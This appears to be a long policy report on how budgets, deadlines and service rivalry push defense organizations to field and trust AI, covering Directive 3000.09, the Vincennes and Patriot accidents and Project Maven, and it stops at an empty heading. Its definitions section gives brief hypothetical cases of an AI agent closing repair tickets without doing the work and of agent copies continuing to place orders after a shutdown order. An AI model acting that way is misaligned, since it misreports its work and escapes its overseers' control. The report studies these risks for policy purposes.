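# Bureaucratic pressure to field and trust AI in defense organizations

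## How the Pentagon decides what to field, and why organizations hurry or resist

Military organizations acquire and use artificial intelligence under pressures that have little to do with the technology itself. Officials work to yearly budgets and delivery dates, branches compete for money and missions, and managers build careers on programs that arrive on time. Critics of military AI fear that these pressures lead organizations to field systems before anyone understands how they behave, and that staff then trust the systems too much. Others argue that the same bureaucracies are too slow and delay useful inventions that would upset established habits.

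The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, is the case with the fullest public record. It has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) train forces and buy most equipment. Combatant commands, such as Central Command in the Middle East, are joint headquarters that use those forces. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, a largely civilian staff, sits above both. It includes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or chief AI office, formed in 2022 to speed up and coordinate work on AI. Fielding means giving a system to operational units, as opposed to developing or testing it.

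### From a stated need to a unit

Suppose an Army unit keeps losing drones because the enemy jams the radio link to the operator. The unit wants a small armed drone with its own image-recognition model, which can circle over an area, find radar vehicles and strike them after the link is lost.

A service normally starts the process by writing a requirement, which states what the system must do. A combatant command can speed this up by declaring an urgent need, but it seldom has money to buy a new weapon, so it depends on a service to buy one. On large programs, a joint body of senior officers traditionally had to approve the requirement too, and a rival service could object at that stage that it already had something similar. In 2025 the Pentagon set out to abolish much of this joint procedure.

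Then the service has to find the money. It drafts its budget well over a year before it can spend the funds, so an unforeseen drone has to displace something that someone already wants. The Office of the Secretary can shift funds toward the drone or away from it. Congress makes the final decision, and a committee may add money that no one requested, withhold funds, or release them only after a test report.

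A company builds prototypes, and government engineers check them against the specification. Operational testing comes later and is harder to pass because ordinary soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions against people playing an enemy that adapts. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) judges the results of the largest programs and any others it chooses to oversee, and it does so independently of the service that wants the weapon. The office lost much of its staff in 2025. By law, a major program cannot enter full-rate production until these tests are complete and the director has reported to Congress. But the director cannot veto a purchase, and the Pentagon may buy a weapon that tested badly. Smaller programs mostly depend on the service's own testers.

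JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, told the Pentagon in 2017 that deep neural networks, which are used for tasks such as image recognition, were immature in reliability, accountability and validation. It doubted that the usual methods for verifying software would work on them. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, cites that finding in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) as a reason why militaries need new testing methods. Testers are looking for assurance, which means evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system is reliable, secure and controllable.

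The drone's software also needs an authority to operate, a signed decision by a security official that its risk to military networks is acceptable. That official takes the blame for a breach and gains little from signing quickly, so finished software can wait a long time for approval. Once the official signs, units can receive the drone for real operations.

### The middle-tier path

A middle-tier program follows a fast acquisition path that skips many of these steps. Congress created the path in late 2015, and the Pentagon left it unused for more than two years. Legislators complained in an official statement that the department had not acted on its new authority, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's senior acquisition official, issued the first guidance in April 2018. In this case, Congress was pressing the bureaucracy to move faster.

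The middle-tier path has two tracks, rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. Under the Department of Defense's *MTA Interim Governance 2* (2019), a rapid prototyping program aims to demonstrate a prototype in an operational environment and leave behind a "residual operational capability" within five years of an approved requirement. A rapid fielding program must start production within six months and finish fielding within five years. Middle-tier programs are exempt from the joint requirements process, as NDIA, the defense industry's trade association, noted in *DOD Instruction 5000.80 Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition* (2020). The U.S. Army's *Middle-Tier Acquisition Policy* (2018) likewise set aside the main acquisition rules except where its own guidance reinstated them.

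"Residual operational capability" means that the soldiers who tried the drone may keep using it afterward. A trial can therefore turn into fielding without the long sequence of decisions that a traditional program would need.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of autonomous weapons

A separate rule closes part of that gap for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, or Directive 3000.09, was in force when an order to update it came in June 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The invented drone is autonomous under this definition because a general class such as "radar vehicles" does not count as a specific group.

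The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It also requires two senior reviews. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. In the first review, officials check, among other things, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its operators intend and that a plan for realistic testing exists. In the second, they check that operators can switch functions off, that someone will monitor for changes in the environment or the data, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram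 the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets requires new reviews.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by firing on materiel in sudden or saturating attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets
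- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system, which leaves out much of what militaries now do with AI. Software that recommends targets for an analyst to choose from needs no senior review, whether it counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon or as no weapon at all. A language model that summarizes intelligence in a headquarters needs none either.

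The directive's testing requirements cover more weapons than its senior reviews do. It requires realistic testing of every weapon it covers, whatever the acquisition path, and its definition of fielding includes prototypes and middle-tier programs. But the operational test office approves test plans only for major programs and those under its oversight. The service that wants a weapon makes the initial judgment on whether it needs senior review, and a working group of officials from across the department will advise on that question when a service asks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

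Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the reviews restrain anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks of such weapons. It cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review the Pentagon set up in 2012. A Pentagon official declined in January 2023 to comment on individual systems. Perhaps no weapon needed review, or programs avoided it, or the reviews took place in secret. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision helped weapon developers by giving them a flowchart and a place to ask questions without adding major new limits.

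### Alignment, control and trust

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A software agent told to clear a repair backlog is misaligned if it closes the tickets when the repairs have not been done.

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. For example, a supply headquarters would lose control of an AI purchasing agent if staff ordered it shut down but copies kept placing orders through accounts that nobody could trace.

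Loss-of-control exposure is how much authority an organization has given to systems it does not understand well enough to correct or withdraw. Two headquarters could use the same frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and have very different exposure. In one, the model drafts reports that officers rewrite. In the other, it assigns reconnaissance flights, and the officers who used to do that have moved to other posts. The model is equally well aligned in both, but the second headquarters has far greater exposure because it could not go back to doing the work by hand. The military customer largely decides the exposure, although the developer can improve the model's alignment.

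Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An analyst who has seen a program label forty trucks correctly may approve the forty-first label at a glance. The bias adds to exposure without any formal decision, because a person who approves everything has in practice handed authority to the machine.

An adoption target is a number or date for AI use that an organization judges itself by, such as the 2023 Replicator initiative's aim of fielding thousands of drones within two years. Such targets measure how much AI is in use, and they cover assurance only if someone writes it into them.

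### What organizations want

The best-known theory of why government bodies act as they do comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who based it on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Most people explain a government's action by its leaders' purpose. Allison added two other explanations. In the first, the organizational account, government action is the output of large bodies following their routines, and leaders can choose only among things those bodies already know how to do. In the second, which he named bureaucratic politics, action results from bargaining among officials who see different sides of a problem because of their jobs.

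The Cuban missile crisis is an example of how routines limit choice. President Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether a small air strike could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as "mobile", and their methods called for extensive bombing of mobile targets, so they did not study a small strike in detail during the first week. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days, but Kennedy had already chosen a blockade.

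Allison also held that most organizations define their health as growth in budget, manpower and territory, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, a set of Penn State course notes on his book. Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force funds by about 4 percent, but the Air Force protested because its share of the total had fallen. Deadlines intensify this competition. An official who hesitates loses the chance to influence a decision, and one who admits uncertainty tends to lose to colleagues who sound sure. That puts testers of machine learning in a weak position, since an honest report on such a system is usually full of uncertainty.

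Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, extended the argument in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, writing that what looks like a deliberate policy may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the government. His most useful idea for this report is organizational essence, the dominant group's view of what the organization's mission should be. Pilots have long dominated the Air Force, and they see its essence as flying combat aircraft. An organization will fight for missions central to its essence and neglect peripheral ones.

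Political scientists have disputed much of this, and some concluded that Allison's models needed rebuilding. Even critics have allowed that bureaucratic politics may matter in budgets and procurement, at least where the president and Congress take little interest. Fielding AI involves both budgets and procurement, but presidents and legislators have lately taken a great deal of interest in it, so they, rather than the bureaucracy, may be responsible for some of the haste.

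Rivalry between services is the clearest case of such competition, and its effects are mixed. Huntington's *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services* (1961) questioned the conventional view that this rivalry necessarily harms efficiency and central control. The Navy's Polaris missile, which submarines could launch from underwater, came out of a budget fight with the Air Force and proved valuable. With AI, rivalry could produce several competing tools, one of which works well, or several networks that cannot share data.

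### How organizations handle dangerous technology

Whether haste leads to disaster depends on how well organizations run risky systems, and sociologists are split into two camps on that question. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways no one planned and failures spread before anyone can step in. Additional safety devices may not help, because they add more parts and interactions.

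Researchers on high-reliability organizations answered with cases such as the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews do dangerous work for years with few accidents. They credit habits such as constant training and vigilance, learning from near misses and rehearsing imagined failures. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists several of these. Scott Sagan then compared the two theories against the safety record of the organizations that handled American nuclear weapons, which had every reason to be careful. In formerly classified archives, he found a series of close calls unknown to outsiders, and his book *The Limits of Safety* challenged the high-reliability researchers' optimism.

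Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One difficulty in applying them to AI is that deck crews repeat the same launches thousands of times with equipment whose faults they know, whereas a unit whose vendor replaces the model every few months has to start learning again.

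Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, describes how engineers gradually came to accept a known problem. They had found on earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they followed the proper procedures and accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone being reckless, if there is a schedule to keep and failures repeatedly cause no harm. If a target-recognition program made errors for months without hurting anyone, people could come to accept those errors in the same way.

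### Two predictions

Bureaucratic theory implies that organizations rush what brings them budget, mission or promotion. The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, is a fair example from before the AI era. Schedule pressure led the program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests. Scharre, who describes the case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, also writes that military institutions have strong reasons to want robust and secure equipment, and often accept lower performance to get it.

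The theory also implies that organizations resist what threatens their established roles. In the 1960s the Navy rejected a version of the F-111 fighter that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had pressed on it. Air Force leaders have never much cared for the mission of supporting ground troops, and in the two decades after the 1991 Gulf War the service put its money into new fighters and developed no dedicated successor to the A-10, a plane that performs that mission. By the same reasoning, an AI tool that adds a budget line and leaves everyone's job intact should be fielded quickly, but one that replaces pilots or gives a rival service the job of finding targets should stall unless someone above the organization forces it through.

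Together, the two predictions could explain either haste or delay after the fact. They are worth testing only if researchers first use an organization's budget and role to predict whether it will hurry or resist. A service that rushed to field a replacement for its favorite aircraft without orders from above would count against them, as would one that held back a lucrative program until its testers were satisfied.

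A simpler explanation for haste is that the threat is real and people die while the military waits. The timing of shortcuts in testing helps distinguish this explanation from bureaucratic pressure. Military need should shorten testing when fighting is close, while bureaucratic pressure should shorten it as budget decisions and announced delivery dates approach, as happened with the V-22.

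## What the Vincennes and Patriot accidents showed, 1988 to 2003

The V-22's managers cut tests to meet a funding date. Two air-defense systems of the same era, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, allow a closer look at how such choices affect combat. Both could already track, classify and engage targets with little human help, and both were involved in accidents. Investigators later reconstructed in detail what the computers did, what the crews believed and what engineers had known beforehand.

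### The Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared the Vincennes's data tapes with the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis, which links the ship's radar, computers and missiles, detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles and tracked it accurately. The misidentification began when an operator queried its transponder and read a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, which the airliner never sent. He had aimed the query at the airfield, and the search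 area did not follow the plane unless he moved it by hand, so he may have picked up a military aircraft there. He announced an F-14, and a colleague labeled the airliner as one on a large screen.

One officer called out that the approaching plane might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, the range at which he had planned to shoot. Then a sailor began to report that the plane was descending, but the tapes show that it climbed from takeoff until the missiles struck at 13,500 feet. Rogers's air-defense adviser passed on the report without checking his own console, where the altitude was rising.

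Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The Vincennes accident is therefore a poor example of automation bias, since the crew trusted one another over correct Aegis data. They had reason to expect an attack because commanders had warned them of Iranian action over the holiday weekend and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Medical specialists who joined the inquiry suggested that the sailor had unconsciously rejected readings that did not fit the attack he expected.

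The design of the displays made his mistake easier to make. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time. The smaller consoles showed it as a number, without indicating whether the plane was rising or falling. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had used earlier versions of such systems in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he asked for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, and he told the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, for *Machine Failing*, that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. RCA's managers had some sound objections, because the screens had little room, operators might be overwhelmed by information, and the radar's beam could make the calculation less accurate. Jaffe's supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for one. According to Jaffe, the Navy gave its comments on the software specification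 in a single meeting of a few hours, and the senior officers advising RCA had not operated such systems.

Officials also knew that the Navy had not tested Aegis rigorously. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that crews in the trials could predict roughly when and from where a threat would come. Newsweek later reported that the Navy could not risk failing those trials because Congress might stop funding Aegis. That is the most direct sign of budget pressure in the case, but it comes from one magazine's investigation, and harder trials might still have missed the altitude problem.

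Another possible explanation is that crew members asked Aegis about a radar contact number the airliner no longer had, and received another plane's altitude. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131 without alerting the crew. The number 4474 later belonged to a different aircraft far away. Roberts and Dotterway (1995) examined this explanation in *The Vincennes Incident*. Fogarty's timeline records that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds, two minutes before the missiles hit, and got an aircraft 110 miles away. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

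The first public account repeated the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the plane was diving outside its normal corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe later recommended better displays. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and to test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and no one faced discipline. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page official report and none to RCA.

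### The clock error at Dhahran, 1991

The Army designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and expected crews to move often, running the system for only a few hours in one place. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army placed Patriots beside airfields and cities and used them against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as the Soviet aircraft.

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the area never fired. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Congress's auditors at GAO traced the failure to a rounding error.

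After its radar detected a possible Scud, the Patriot calculated where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside that region, called the range gate. The calculation depended on the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second and converted that count to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so each converted time was slightly too small.

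GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds for every tick of the clock. An hour has 36,000 ticks, so the error after one hour was about 0.0034 seconds. After 100 hours it was:

3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

At about 2,000 meters per second, the speed that GAO's table implies, a Scud travels 687 meters in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
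|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 meters.)

The Army had enough information to work out how long a Patriot could run before it would lose a Scud. On February 11, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Because the error grows in proportion to time, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, and the system would then lose a Scud, but no one in the office made this calculation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to stop a Scud.

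The office corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting, but it did not say how long, because officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot long enough to cause the error. Crews could have cleared the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

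American commanders had also refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and the data revealed the problem.

Ding writes that the Army did not give the fix priority, but GAO reports that the office had new code ready within five days and that officials blamed the late delivery on wartime transport. The bigger failure was the vague warning, since a message telling crews to restart every few hours would have been enough. A quicker bureaucracy would have saved the soldiers, and haste to field the Patriot does not explain their deaths. Iraq was firing missiles, and the Army needed the Patriot because it had nothing better.

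### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorize each shot. In its automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, writes that one of the main contractor's engineers told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where it was far easier to mistake one object for another.

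Early studies, including Hawley's, found the Patriot's automatic mode too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the mode, but kept it because the software was available and might help in a massive attack.

In 1991, Scuds arrived too fast for Patriot crews to manage each step, so the crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was proud of the Patriot after the war, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit and there were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then put less experienced soldiers in the crews, shortened their training and taught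 them to trust the system without question.

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense, killing both airmen. Testers had already found that the Patriot could make this mistake, but the Army did not correct it or cover it in training, according to Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes. The equipment for telling friend from foe had also performed badly in exercises. A Defense Science Board panel that reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005 said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

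Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. No one was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that officers could take a second look before anything fired. The safeguard failed about a week later, when interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley believes the officer either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

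Hawley counts two shootdowns in 11 Patriot engagements (18 percent), while Ding counts three incidents in 12 (25 percent) because he includes the F-16.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Their training was mostly rote drills, which qualified them for duty quickly but gave them little practice with difficult cases. He argues that a highly automated weapon becomes, in effect, fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained, regardless of the rules on human control. He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then taking over within a minute.

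The Army has since accepted that the Patriot can be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes recurred in tests whenever events did not go as planned. The Army had ignored his advice, so he has a stake in this account, but his 1992 warning is still credible because he wrote it 11 years before the shootdowns. He also supports high automation against large missile salvos, which could overwhelm a crew that distrusts the system too much.

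### Did slow, one-way development cause the accidents?

Ding argues that the decisive errors came long before the shooting. The Pentagon usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors wrote down the requirements, designed the system, built it and tested it in that order. The soldiers and sailors who would use it saw it near the end, when changes were expensive. Ding thinks this caused accidents in three ways:

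- Designers produced confusing displays, as on the Vincennes.
- Developers did not learn how crews would really use the equipment, as at Dhahran.
- Users found faults that nobody would pay to fix so late, as with the Patriot's trouble in telling friend from foe.

Hawley told Ding that he found an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. He blames program offices that judge themselves mainly by schedule and funding. Hawley watched the program for decades, and his account is the strongest link between the Patriot's failures and the bureaucratic pressures this report describes.

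Perrow's normal-accident theory best fits the F/A-18 shootdown, in which radar interference, an ambiguous order and a missile looking for a new target combined within moments. The swapped track number on the Vincennes may be another case. The theory poorly fits Dhahran, where engineers understood the fault and had already written the fix, and the Tornado shootdown, where testers had seen the danger.

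High-reliability research would direct attention to the crews. On the Vincennes, for example, the officer coordinating air defense had not finished qualifying for that post. Ding replies that experienced crews would also have struggled, because the displays were poor and the Patriot gave them very little time. But the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and did not have Aegis, judged the same airliner no threat, and two of his crew took it for a commercial flight. The comparison is imperfect, since the plane was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not in a gunfight. Even so, it suggests that people and circumstances mattered more than Ding allows.

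Ding's selection of cases is also a weakness. If most military software of the period was built with the waterfall process, so were systems that never killed anyone by mistake, and the process alone cannot explain these accidents. As a contrast, he describes Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that worked directly with users during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul and repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. He concedes that this was a single mission and that a planning tool has different stakes from a weapon.

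The explanations are compatible, and Hawley accepts parts of all of them. He calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents, says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organizations, and blames the waterfall development process. Ding's account is the most useful for deciding what to change, because it identifies when officials could still have acted cheaply.

The slowness of the waterfall process also helped keep known faults in place. A faster process would be safer if the time saved went into testing software with its users and correcting it before wider use, but not if it only delivered the same untested product sooner. Ding notes that the Pentagon tends to promote newer software methods for their efficiency and seldom for their safety.

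### What applies to machine learning

The human problems behind these accidents apply almost unchanged to AI. A system performs well, its users stop checking it, and commanders cut the training that would have helped them notice a failure. A unit may also use a tool in conditions its makers never expected, as the Army did with the Patriot in 1991. Better algorithms do not remove these problems, and a more reliable system may make them worse because its users see fewer errors to learn from. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report that treats Aegis and the Patriot as precedents for AI weapons, argues that design choices largely determine how well people can oversee a system, before it is ever fielded. The Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode supports that view, though the Army's later changes to training and firing procedures show that users retain some influence over oversight.

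The technical lessons apply less well to neural networks. Engineers could trace the Dhahran failure to an error in a specific calculation, work out how the error would grow, and write a correction they could check by arithmetic. A neural network that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher seldom has one faulty line of code to repair. Its developers can retrain it on more examples, but they must then test it again, because the new version may fail on images that the old one got right. Someone who had done the calculation could also have warned the Dhahran crew to restart the system within 20 hours, but developers of image-recognition models can rarely give users such an exact limit.

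Ding's remedy of changing tools often in response to users needs care for the same reason. An update that fixes a fault soldiers reported may also force them to relearn when to doubt the tool.

The Patriot was also easier to withdraw than some AI tools may be. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without approval, even in self-defense. This effectively took them out of the fight, because approval would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

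## Project Maven and the services' rival networks, 2017 to 2024

Project Maven, the Pentagon's first attempt to use deep neural networks in combat operations, avoided most of the habits that Ding blames for the Aegis and Patriot accidents. Its developers gave early versions to the analysts who would use the software and revised it within days. They also worked to a public deadline, for which the Pentagon set no accuracy requirement.

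### The 2017 deadline

By 2017 American drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. A team working around the clock could examine only a fraction of one drone's footage, according to Allen (2017), and much of the work consisted of counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. On April 26 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed the memo published as the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to field technology to help analyze drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. He wanted the work done in 90-day sprints, with monthly reports to him, the first due five days later. The memo sets no accuracy threshold and requires no testing. Work sent a copy to the operational test office but did not include it in the steering group.

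Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the team, publicly promised that algorithms would be in the field by the end of the calendar year. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

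The December deadline served to prove to a slow institution that it could field this kind of software at all. Nothing in the public record suggests that the campaign made December a better date than the following March. The Pentagon had limited the risk beforehand by following outside experts' advice to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would do little damage. Allen put the cost at about $70 million.

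To train the software, people labeled more than 150,000 images by hand. The immediate goal was to recognize 38 classes of objects. The software drew a box around each object in the video, classified it and followed it. Minotaur, a program the Navy and Marine Corps already used, then calculated the object's coordinates and placed it on a map.

The first algorithms reached analysts in December 2017, about six months after the money arrived. They worked on video from ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). After a few days the software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60 percent of the time. The team updated it six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 percent. The software had been trained on archived footage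 from a different area. The new area had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals the software had not seen before. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the team refined the software during its first days in a new place because of such differences.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the Maven team met its deadline in Somalia, but special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found some value in it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

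The two accounts may describe different sites or use different measures. A program can find most of the real objects even when most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose a video contains 100 vehicles, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also labels 120 rocks, shadows and animals as vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but only 40 percent of its alerts are right. An analyst dismissing three false alerts for every two correct ones might well unplug it.

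Allen reported strong praise from users in the month of the first deployment. Manson's account deserves more weight on operators' reactions because she conducted hundreds of interviews over several years, after the deadline no longer affected anyone's reputation. Kraus warns, however, that some of Manson's sources may have given her a selective view.

On either account, the developers did not know how the software would perform in the theater when they sent it there. Cukor defended this by arguing that putting AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and to build soldiers' trust (Manson, 2026, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book). The jump from 60 to 80 percent partly supports him, because the archived video could not have shown the team that unfamiliar ground. But his argument works best for a trial in which analysts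 compare the machine's labels with their own and record the errors, and it weakens once people begin to act on the output.

### From counting cars to choosing targets

Manson writes that Cukor and his backers had always meant to use AI for targeting. If so, the low stakes that made early fielding acceptable were temporary.

Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, although many potential users remained reluctant. Google, one of its first suppliers, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work, so the Pentagon lost a working tool for reasons unrelated to its performance.

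At first, users saw Maven's detections inside whatever video software they already had. Cukor wanted a single digital map on which a soldier could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. He had hoped Google would build this, then called Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and the result was the Maven Smart System. Manson tells this story in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) and adds that Cukor's push for a single map was controversial within the Maven team. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, so the company had a strong incentive to make the product work.

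The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina that deploys at short notice, began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practiced finding possible targets, excluding unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units that could fire. The first exercises were simulations, and later ones used live ammunition. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so the people who had asked for each new version could soon use it. Once, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with its developers to improve it.

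General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets and set no fixed development milestones, so the team was free to change direction. But the team could do well on that measure by working faster, without getting any better at telling a launcher from a truck.

Probasco found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which drew on more than 2,000 staff. Her evidence comes largely from interviews with people who built or used the system, and exercises are less demanding than wars. Even so, any commander would find it hard to refuse such a large reduction in staff. Army leaders also wanted firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 had to reach that rate with one person on each decision, each person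 would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks.

The war in Ukraine brought the system into steady operational use. In February 2022 its algorithms could not yet handle Ukrainian snow or Russian tanks, so Maven's suppliers retrained them overnight on new imagery. By May the corps was regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid the legal meaning of "target". On its busiest day it sent 267. Kraus recounts that one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a "rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" An observer could not have told whether he was checking each one properly or showing automation bias.

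### The 60 percent evaluation

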